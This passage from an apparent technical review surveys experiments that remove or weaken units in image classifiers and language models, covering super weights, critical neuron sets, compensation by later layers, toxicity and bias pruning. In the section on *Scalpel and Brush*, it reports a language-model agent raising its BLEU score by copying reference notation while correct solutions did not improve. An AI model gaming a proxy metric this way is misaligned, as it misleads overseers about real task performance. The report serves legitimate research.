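Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, because removing a selective unit does most of its harm to a few classes and so has little effect on average accuracy.

What activates a unit partly indicates which class its removal will harm most. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict that class from how well the unit's activations matched labelled visual concepts. The classifier was right for 38.7% of units from networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

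Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect.

Training also affects how concentrated the damage is. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made each unit in the last convolutional layer less critical to any one class, but left far fewer units with a recognisable subject. Batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, made the units in Morcos and colleagues' networks less selective and the networks more tolerant of removals. The networks that best tolerate careless pruning may therefore have the fewest units that a mentor can interpret.

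### Removals that help and pairs that interact

In a very small network, researchers can examine every unit and every pair of units. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits. The network reached 94.6% accuracy, and they then removed units from its first hidden layer.

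| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Main effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fall by more than 80 |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 rises by 5.7 |
| 20 | −14.6 | 1, 6 and 9 fall |
| 19 | −11.6 | 1 falls much more than any other |
| 6 | −1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe because it seems to help recognise only one digit, but three of the other units in the table matter more overall. The amount a unit's incoming weights had changed during training was a better guide to its importance. Unit 6 and three other units whose removal did little harm had kept weights close to their random starting values. The same relationship held on average across 20 more networks. A developer can measure this change in weights without testing the network, but it doesn't show what the unit detects.

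Removing unit 3 made the network better at recognising fives but much worse overall. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had given up accuracy on a few fives to get many other digits right. As with the rescaled bed classifier, though, the damaged network may just answer "5" more often. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to count how often it wrongly answers "5".

Some pairs behaved like the redundant units in the earlier theoretical examples. For one pair, the network correctly recognised more than half of all sixes after either unit was removed, but misread them after both were removed. Removing two units together could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy on fives rose by 3.14 points after removing unit 5, by 0.45 after removing unit 10, and by 5.16 after removing both. The number of pairs to test grows quickly with layer size,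 from 190 in a layer of 20 units to about 295,000 in a layer of 768.

### Training with more or less selectivity

All of these experiments removed units from finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that this shows only how a network copes without a unit that was present throughout its training. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore added selectivity to the loss that training reduces:

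total loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network for every value of α. The table shows results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

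Accuracy improved when the units became less selective, and fell below its original level only when average selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in the other two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet20 lost no accuracy after a 2.5-fold reduction and about 2% after a 20-fold reduction, and a network based on VGG16 lost about 1% after a tenfold reduction.

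The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty would not affect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

Despite these results, removing the waterfall unit from a finished network could still impair its recognition of waterfalls. A network that learns without selective units can spread its evidence about waterfalls over many units, but one that has already concentrated the evidence in a single unit cannot do this until somebody retrains it. The experiment does weaken the idea that a network must have a readable unit for each thing it recognises. A mentor might find plenty to judge in one network and almost nothing in another that is equally accurate.

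Selective units may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then declined over the next few passes, except in the last of the network's four modules. Strongly penalising selectivity in the other three modules from the start lowered accuracy, but doing so only after the first pass had little effect. The researchers conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from early training.

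Removing the leftover units from a trained network did less damage than removing random units, but in the last module, removing the most selective units did more. The last-module result is encouraging for human-guided pruning, because CRAYON and FIND both edited the units just before the output. Morcos and colleagues, however, found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers, perhaps because they removed units one at a time and so could have missed redundancy, while Ranadive and colleagues removed many together.

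### Units whose role depends on the examples

A unit may appear important for a class only because of the particular photographs used to test it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect such units. They looked for circuits, parts of a network that are sufficient for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. The usual method scores every unit on a set of crocodile pictures, keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

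Anani and colleagues repeated this selection 1,000 times for each class, each time randomly leaving out about 60% of the class's 50 photographs. They kept a unit only if they could conclude with high confidence that it would be selected in more than 95% of such samples. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes for ResNet-101, a 101-layer network. They chose the circuits using ImageNet photographs and tested them on other collections as well.

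| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Objects in unusual settings, poses or weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |

On ImageNet, the best certified circuits kept about 34% of the units, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. Keeping every unit that appeared in more than half of the 1,000 selections worked less well, so the improvement came from the strict threshold as well as from averaging many selections. A mentor might also have rejected some of the dropped units. For digital watches, the stable units responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists.

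These scores do not show that the circuits are better general classifiers, because the researchers built a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on pictures of that class. A network that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. The pictures in a fourth shifted collection, ImageNet-O, show objects outside the network's list of classes, so no answer can be right, yet the certified circuits scored 98% there, compared with 93% for ordinary circuits. This suggests that the score partly measures how readily a circuit outputs its class. The benefit also varied with the type of network. On a vision transformer, the best scores of the two kinds of circuit differed by no more than about two points.

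"Certified" means that the decision to keep or drop a unit is mathematically guaranteed not to change if the set of photographs changes slightly. With the settings used for images, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. Anani and colleagues could extend it to as many as 59 such changes and keep the advantage over ordinary circuits, but this required 1,000 photographs per class.

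A unit can appear important in every sample and still detect the wrong thing. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water. A random sample of 20 waterbird pictures would contain about 19 with water, so a lake unit would probably appear important every time and survive the selection. The method can remove chance effects of a small sample, but unlike a mentor, it can't detect a cue that is present in almost every example.

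### What a mentor can infer from a readable unit

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures of what activates a unit encourage three unverified assumptions: that the pictures are typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the unit represents how the network works as a whole. They recommend turning impressions from such pictures into predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

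If a unit appears to detect lakes, a mentor could predict that removing it will change answers mainly on photographs with lakes, and more often when the unit responds strongly. If the network instead represents lakes across many units, removing the corresponding direction across the whole layer should change more answers than removing the unit alone. A developer can test both predictions before deciding what to edit. If removing the unit changes almost nothing, the mentor may have described it correctly but have no reason to prune it alone.

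A developer can therefore use a readable unit to guess which images to test first, but not to estimate how much damage removing it will do or to conclude that other classes are safe. The developer should compare accuracy on every class before and after the edit, and count how often the network wrongly predicts each class. For the bed unit, a mentor would probably have thought to check bedrooms, but only a check of every class would have revealed the larger loss on youth hostels.

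## Damage, compensation and recovery in language models

A developer can check an image classifier for new errors class by class, but language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually start with perplexity, a general measure of damage. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about each word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In the experiments below, researchers or programs chose what to remove, and no mentor judged the units.

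### Single weights that a model can't lose

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, report that the vast majority of a language model's parameters have minimal influence on its performance, while a small subset has a disproportionately large influence. They found this in models of different families and sizes.

The extreme case is the removal of a single weight. Each layer of these models contains a block of neurons, and a matrix called the down-projection combines their activations and adds the result to the main stream that runs between layers. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one down-projection weight in an early layer of Llama-7B to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other large ones, some larger than it. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

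| Edit to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each of nine models. Pruning a neuron would delete any super weight among its outgoing weights. Phi-3-mini has the most super weights, and all six belong to two neurons, according to the listed positions.

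The super weight in Llama-7B multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous one. This enormous activation stays the same size through the later layers and appears in the same position whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, whereas the edited model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

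A spike that barely changes between inputs works like a bias. Replacing it with its average at that position should therefore do little harm, but replacing it with zero severely damages the model. A mentor who judges neurons by what activates them could easily reject a neuron with such a spike as irrelevant, because it behaves the same way on every text and so has no recognisable subject.

Models may not need such large spikes to perform well, just as image classifiers could do without highly selective units. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) trained models with different optimisation settings and found that spike size varied largely independently of perplexity.

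In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removals in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues identified, and all five models collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions in a four-choice science test correctly, down from 73.3%. A multiple-choice test can hide most of the damage because picking the most probable of four given answers is much easier than writing one.

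Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest down-projection weights to zero in five other models, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But size was already known to be a poor guide to which weights matter, since Llama-7B could lose 7,000 large weights with little harm. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, which Subramanian and colleagues did not try on the five models. The results therefore show that the removed weights are expendable, but leave open whether others are critical.

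### Neurons that are critical only together

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*) did find critical neurons in one of those five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and in versions of two others. They studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one by one, keeping each at zero, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

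Removing three neurons was enough in six of the models, while Qwen2.5-32B required removing 45. Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, removing the critical neurons reduced scores to zero on all seven tests, including tests of factual knowledge, programming and mathematics.

For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues also removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons.

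| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A model that gave the same probability to each of 150,000 possible next words would have a perplexity of 150,000. Both edited models had a higher perplexity, so they gave the correct words less probability than random guessing would.

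These four neurons compensate for one another, like the redundant units in the theoretical examples, so testing them one at a time would be badly misleading. In the larger model, removing one of them alone lowered perplexity slightly, from 13.47 to 13.44, which a developer would record as a small improvement. Removing the same neuron after the other three raised perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563.

Common ways of ranking neurons also failed to find these sets. Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations, or with the steepest slopes of perplexity, and this did only modest damage to the three largest models. The slope can be close to zero for a neuron with working substitutes, as in the earlier example of a saturated pair.

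### How later layers compensate

Neurons can compensate for a missing neuron because they already performed the same function, or because the rest of the network changes its behaviour when that neuron is missing. Researchers can detect the second kind of compensation by comparing two measurements.

Each component of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, and the last step turns the stream into a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct word's score, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that score falls when someone removes the component and lets the later layers respond.

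Suppose an attention head, a component that moves information between words, contributes 2 to the correct word's score (its direct effect), and the other components contribute 3, for a score of 5. Removing the head changes the input to the later layers, which respond by raising the other components' contribution from 3 to 4. The score therefore falls only to 4, so the head's total effect is 1, and the network has recovered half of the loss. A developer who measured only the total effect would underestimate the head's contribution. If the later layers had recovered the whole loss, the total effect would have been 0, and the head would have appeared to contribute nothing.

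When McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer from a language model, a later layer compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. If removing an earlier layer has already lowered that score, these late layers can restore part of it by lowering it less. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't depend on training with missing units.

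Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families. Recovery was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it exceeded the original loss. Part of the recovery came from the final normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model scores the next word. For example, if the stream consists of the numbers 4 and 3, normalisation divides both by their overall length, √(4² + 3²) = 5, to give 0.8 and 0.6. If the first number came entirely from a component that someone removes, the stream becomes 0 and 3, its length is 3, and the second number becomes 1 after normalisation. The second number now has more influence on the score, although no other layer has changed its output in response to the removal.

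Compensation makes an edit less damaging, but it can also undo the intended change. If the mentor suppresses a unit that promotes an unwanted word and later layers restore that word's score, the mentor will see little improvement and may conclude that the unit was harmless.

An exploratory forum report on Gemma 2 2B, based on about 20 hours of work, illustrates the influence of a few neurons and its limits. Its author compared neurons' activations on pairs of similar prompts, such as those leading to "Austin" and "Sacramento", and ranked the neurons by the product gδ, the slope term of the earlier expansion, where δ is the difference in activation between the two prompts. Giving one neuron in the Austin prompt its activation from the Sacramento prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. In another test, editing the top 100 neurons shifted the score by 11.06, compared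 with 0.05 for random neurons.

Predictions based on the slope were accurate for edits to a few neurons but too high for edits to many. The author attributes the overestimates to normalisation and to interactions with later layers. One reader objected that sorting neurons by their gradients would find influential ones anyway, so the comparison with random neurons is less impressive than it looks. The author calls the results highly experimental, and they don't establish how often such small sets of neurons exist.

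### Relearning what an edit removed

Compensation happens immediately, without any change to the weights. A network can also recover through further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons associated with particular concepts from language models and then retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. The pruned concepts reappeared in earlier layers and in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. These neurons then represented both their original concepts and the pruned ones.

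Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier similarly replaced "forest" with "bamboo" when they retrained it. In both cases, the training examples still rewarded the removed concept, and the network had other units that could represent it. The behaviour may therefore return even if the pruned unit stays pruned, so developers have to test for it again after any further training.

The critical weights seem more stable. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same positions before and after models were trained to follow instructions, and Qin and colleagues report the same for critical neurons after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But nobody had removed anything from these models before the extra training, so the results don't show whether a model could rebuild a critical neuron after losing it.

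Training only a model's most important weights can also damage it. Subramanian and colleagues trained the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the four-choice science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, leaving out the super weights, accuracy rose to 64.2%. The random comparison was run only once, but a gap of nearly 38 points is hard to attribute to chance. A list of a model's most important units is therefore a poor guide to which weights to retrain when repairing it.

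### An agent that prunes and repairs a model

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent choose the edits. The agent could inspect the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematical model, and write its own analysis programs. In each run it could score up to 50 edits on a development set, but it had no access to the final tests. The researchers set the objective, and the agent did the work that a mentor and a developer would otherwise share.

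The first task was to improve the model's solutions to second-order differential equations, as measured by BLEU. BLEU counts how many short sequences of symbols an answer shares with a reference answer, so it rewards similar notation rather than correctness. The researchers checked correctness separately and didn't tell the agent the results. The table covers 50 development problems and includes two rows from their other experiments.

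| Edit | BLEU | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 88% |
| Agent's edit, first run | 0.590 | 80% |
| Random edits of the same size in the same layers | 0.463–0.468 | 82–86% |
| Agent's edit at 1.5 times its strength | 0.542 | 40% |
| Random 5% of neurons pruned from each layer | 0.436 | 48% |

Altering the same number of weights at random had almost no effect on BLEU, so the gain depended on what the agent changed. In all three runs, the agent found that BLEU depended on how formulas were written, and it raised the score by making the model write them in the style of the references, for example by adding braces. The change in style generalised to new problems, where BLEU rose by similar amounts but the share of correct solutions did not rise.

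The last two rows show that a model can lose many correct solutions with little or no drop in BLEU. At 1.5 times its intended strength, the edit halved the number of correct solutions while BLEU stayed well above its original level. A developer who increases an offset until the score stops improving could cause the same damage. Most neurons can be removed one at a time without much harm, but pruning a random 5% of all neurons, or 12,500, eliminated nearly half of the model's correct solutions. BLEU fell by only 0.025.

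In the second task, the agent had to prune as many neurons as possible without lowering average BLEU by more than 0.01 on any of three types of equation. Its three runs removed 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the neurons. The two smaller sets also met the limit on both final tests. They shared 86 neurons, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,700. One set came mainly from the last layers and the other from the first. Two mentors' recommendations could likewise differ almost entirely and both pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a mentor has found the units that don't matter. The researchers did not test removing both sets together, so these results don't show that the model would still meet the limit without both.

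Koltcov and colleagues also measured how much lost performance a repair could recover. Removing one of the model's 28 layers lowered the share of correct second-order solutions on the first final test from 81% to 64%. Two repairs, each limited to 131,072 of the remaining weights, raised the share to 71% and 72%. Another repair, fitted to the reference answers, brought the model's notation closer to the references on the other two types of equation, but the repaired model solved none of the second-order equations in the development set.

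The researchers also asked the same model to name the emotion in short comments, and used a stricter random control for pruning. The agent had to preserve a score based on which of seven emotions the model assigned the highest probability. The largest set of neurons it pruned contained 55% of the total. On the first final test, pruning this set changed the score only from 0.179 to 0.178, while pruning random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer reduced it to about 0.10, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. On the second final test, however, pruning the agent's set lowered the score from 0.197 to 0.150. The original model was also barely better than chance at the task, so there was little performance to preserve.

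The score also did not reflect a more obvious failure. The pruned model named one of the seven emotions in only 7% of its free-form answers, down from 39%.

Three of the agent's eight final edits, counted across both kinds of equation task and the removal of layers, failed the first final test. All three had passed on the development set by less than one problem. This looks like the overfitting to chance described earlier, since the agent had tried several edits on only 50 problems per type and kept the best.

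## Suppressing chosen neurons in language models to change a behaviour

To change one behaviour of a language model without damaging the rest, a developer has to find the neurons that matter specifically to that behaviour. People can help by labelling examples of text that does and doesn't show the unwanted behaviour. The developer runs the model on both kinds of text, ranks the neurons by how differently they respond to each, and suppresses those at the top. The human judgement comes from whoever labelled the examples or wrote the prompts. A program uses it to choose the neurons, so nobody has to inspect them individually.

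A neuron may respond to unwanted text without making the model produce it, like the autoencoder features that detected a word but did not promote it. The examples used to choose neurons also cover only some of the situations in which the behaviour occurs, so those neurons may not affect the behaviour in other situations.

### Weakening neurons that detect toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, introduced AURA, which weakens each neuron according to how well it detects toxic text. They ran language models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled Wikipedia comments, and recorded each neuron's highest response to each sentence. They then calculated the neuron's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that is no better than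 chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If the AUROC is above 0.5, the edit multiplies the neuron's response by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a neuron's highest response in each of four toxic sentences is 7, 6, 4 and 2, and in each of five non-toxic sentences is 5, 3, 1, 0 and −1. The toxic sentence has the higher response in 17 of the 20 possible toxic/non-toxic pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85 and α is 1 − 2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.3. Multiplying the neuron's responses by α reduces a 7 to 2.1, and also reduces a response of 5 to a harmless sentence to 1.5. The developer can make the edit permanent by multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.3. Neurons that respond more to non-toxic text have an AUROC below 0.5 and stay as they are.

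Suau and colleagues compared AURA with setting the best detectors to zero. They had the models continue 5,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection taken from the web, and scored the continuations with a classifier. The table covers three of their seven models and includes perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average score on five common-sense tests.

| Model | Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Common sense |
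|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.380 | 6.24 | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | AURA | 0.173 | 6.96 | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | Zeroing | 0.103 | 6.78 | 0.569 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.379 | 5.98 | 0.531 |
| Llama 2 7B | AURA | 0.218 | 7.96 | 0.529 |
| Llama 2 7B | Zeroing | 0.131 | 7.92 | 0.489 |
| Falcon-7B | None | 0.382 | 9.00 | 0.504 |
| Falcon-7B | AURA | 0.180 | 9.52 | 0.480 |
| Falcon-7B | Zeroing | 0.346 | 8.99 | 0.507 |

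AURA's best result was on Mistral-7B, where it reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. Zeroing reduced toxicity further on that model and raised perplexity slightly less. It did the same on Llama 2, but lowered the common-sense score by about four points. On the other five models, zeroing barely reduced toxicity. Zeroing also had an advantage over AURA, which has no settings to tune, because the researchers tried different numbers of neurons and reported the best result that raised perplexity by less than 2.

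Further tests on another model, MPT-7B, show why weakening neurons is usually safer than zeroing them. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000, whereas applying AURA to the same neurons raised it by only 0.34. Halving the responses of a well-chosen number of top detectors reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the best version of zeroing. This fits the earlier calculation, in which weakening a unit was better than removing it. Weakening random neurons instead hardly changed toxicity and raised perplexity.

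*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.2-3B, where switching components off completely raised perplexity from 12.96 to 135.37 in one test. Weakening them instead kept the increase below 10. The paper also notes that a toxicity score of zero can mean the model has become incoherent, since nonsensical text is rarely offensive.

AURA's effect carried over from Wikipedia comments to openings from the web, and human annotators also judged the edited models' continuations about half as toxic on average. In a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, AURA roughly halved toxicity even when the prompt told the model to be toxic. It failed for a few prompts that asked the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues suspect that the Jigsaw sentences did not cover these qualities, which would mean that the labels limited what the edit could correct.

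An edit can also affect words that were not used to choose it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) chose attention heads in Mistral using toxic words from the model's answers. Intervening on these heads also made other toxic words less frequent, while intervening on random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it.

AURA also raised perplexity on toxic text by a median of 193, so the edited models assign such text very low probability. This is intended when a model generates text, but it could be a drawback when a model has to summarise or moderate abusive comments. Suau and colleagues suggest that editing only when needed might preserve more of the model's abilities. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) tests this idea on Mistral-7B, using directions in the activations instead of single neurons. Removing toxic directions from the last layer lowered toxicity from 50.39%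 to 31.39% but noticeably raised perplexity. A version controlled by a classifier lowered toxicity to 28.60%, with perplexity close to that of the gentlest edit in the comparison.

### Racial bias in different kinds of decision

Toxic language is often recognisable from the words themselves, whatever the topic. Racial bias can take a different form in each decision, so it may be harder to remove in general. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons chosen for one kind of decision also account for bias in another.

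They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much a buyer should offer a named person for a car, a chair or one of eight other products. The prompts differed only in the seller's name, which Americans tend to associate with either Black or white people. The researchers used 64 names and collected 100 answers per prompt. They measured bias by the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean for Black names − mean for white names) / pooled standard deviation

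If the average offers were $400 and $430, with a standard deviation of $50, the SMD would be −0.6. The unedited model's average SMD was −0.59, so it suggested offering less to sellers with Black-associated names.

Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weight and adding up the results over the prompt. They averaged the scores separately for Black names and white names, then ranked the neurons for each group. They set to zero every neuron that was in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names. This rule does not use the price the model suggests. For attention heads, they used a similar rule based on the amount of attention from later words to the name.

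The table gives the average SMD over the ten products. For the third row, the researchers pruned only components that the rule had selected for all nine other products. For the last row, they pruned components selected in all nine prompts on other topics: the hourly cost of services, the time to set aside for hobbies, and the share of income to save.

| Prompts used to choose what to prune | SMD, neurons | SMD, attention heads |
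|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, hobbies and savings | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons chosen for the exact question being tested nearly eliminated the average difference. For a new product, pruning removed about two thirds of the difference. Pruning neurons chosen from other kinds of decision removed only 37%, and pruning attention heads chosen that way removed almost none. The paper describes the 37% as transfer from financial decisions to purchases, although the prompts also covered services and hobbies. Stanford University's *New study takes novel approach to mitigating bias in LLMs* says the researchers also tested hiring decisions, but none of the paper's prompts concerns hiring.

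The decline in the table may exaggerate how specific the bias is to each decision, because the edits also differed in size. A neuron had to appear in nine lists to count as shared, and the edit based on other decisions changed the fewest components. Removing fewer neurons could by itself leave more of the bias in place. Pruning the same number of neurons each time, with random sets of that size for comparison, would distinguish between the two explanations.

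The lists provide some support for the researchers' interpretation. Only about 12% to 16% of the neurons selected for other decisions were also on a given product's list, a smaller share than the products had in common with one another. The overlap was greatest for services and smallest for hobbies. But the product and service questions both asked for an amount in dollars, while the hobby questions asked for hours, so some of the shared neurons may relate more to the form of the answer than to race.

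The side effects of pruning are also uncertain. At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were numbers within the unpruned model's usual range, but this only shows that the models could still suggest a plausible amount. Pruning the neurons that are in a top 40% list but not in a top 35% list removes at least 5% of the neurons, and removing that share at random badly damaged Koltcov and colleagues' mathematical model. A developer would need to test a pruned model on unrelated tasks before using it.

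Ma and colleagues conclude that companies deploying a model should be legally responsible for its bias in their particular use, since its developer can't foresee every use. Their experiment covers one model and a few ways of choosing components, so a better way of choosing them might generalise further. But it shows that an edit's success on the prompts used to choose it is poor evidence that it will work on others, even those that differ only in the product for sale.

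Earlier results for attention heads were more encouraging. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) found that heads which increased one social bias tended to increase others too, except for religious bias. In GPT-2, one head worsened all five biases examined. These findings are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who compared bias against the same group in different decisions, whereas the 2023 paper compared biases against different groups.

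### Neurons that push in opposite directions

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, made much smaller edits. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. They scored each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. They then set between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, out of 131,072 in the smallest model.

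They tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer, so choosing a particular person may reflect a stereotype. Others give enough information. A positive score means the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means they lean away from it. The table gives the percentage scores for religion.

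| Model | Neurons set to zero | Too little information | Enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced the bias on questions with too little information to answer but increased it on the others. Removing 40 increased it on both. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in the score, which discards the direction of each neuron's response. Suppose some neurons add 8 to a model's preference for the stereotyped answer and others subtract 3, for a total of 5. Removing a neuron that adds 2 lowers the total to 3. If the developer also removes the neurons that subtract 3, the total rises to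 6, higher than the original 5.

The same edit can also improve the output for one prompt and worsen it for another. After the researchers removed five neurons associated with race, a story in which a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man became one in which the officer wanted to search him. The same removal added hostile neighbours to a story about a Latino family. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the range of effects, so they don't show how common each effect is.

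The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance across four edits and five tests of general ability. Each edit removed five or 20 neurons, so the figure does not cover the removal of 40. The bias tests include no comparison with removing random neurons, and changes of a point or two may be due to chance. The larger model's change of 5.5 points is more convincing, though it left the model biased in the opposite direction.

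The chosen neurons also depended on the language of the prompts. For the two Llama models, the researchers compared the top 1% of neurons for English prompts with the top 1% for Spanish prompts. Of all the neurons on at least one list, between 13% and 20% were on both. Two random lists would share about 0.5%, so the English and Spanish lists are related, but a developer can't assume that an English list will work for Spanish.

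Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer can avoid the problem of not knowing which way each one pushes it. Martra and colleagues describe work in which Voria and colleagues selected only the neurons in BERT models that pushed towards a stereotyped answer. Removing them consistently made the models less confident in that answer. To do something similar, Martra and colleagues propose collecting prompt pairs in which people already know which prompt leads to the biased response. The score could then keep its sign, which the developer could use to decide whether to weaken or strengthen each neuron.

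### Pruning shortcuts

Some unwanted behaviour comes from shortcuts that worked on earlier data but produce wrong answers on a new task. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that support these shortcuts. Unusually, they pruned the neurons that contributed most to the model's answers, on the theory that some of the most influential neurons are also the least reliable.

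For ten examples from the new task, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The estimate averages slopes as in SHIFT, but over the neuron's weights instead of its activation. They then tried removing the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the neurons in each layer, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy. Choosing the layer and percentage requires correct answers, although ranking the neurons does not.

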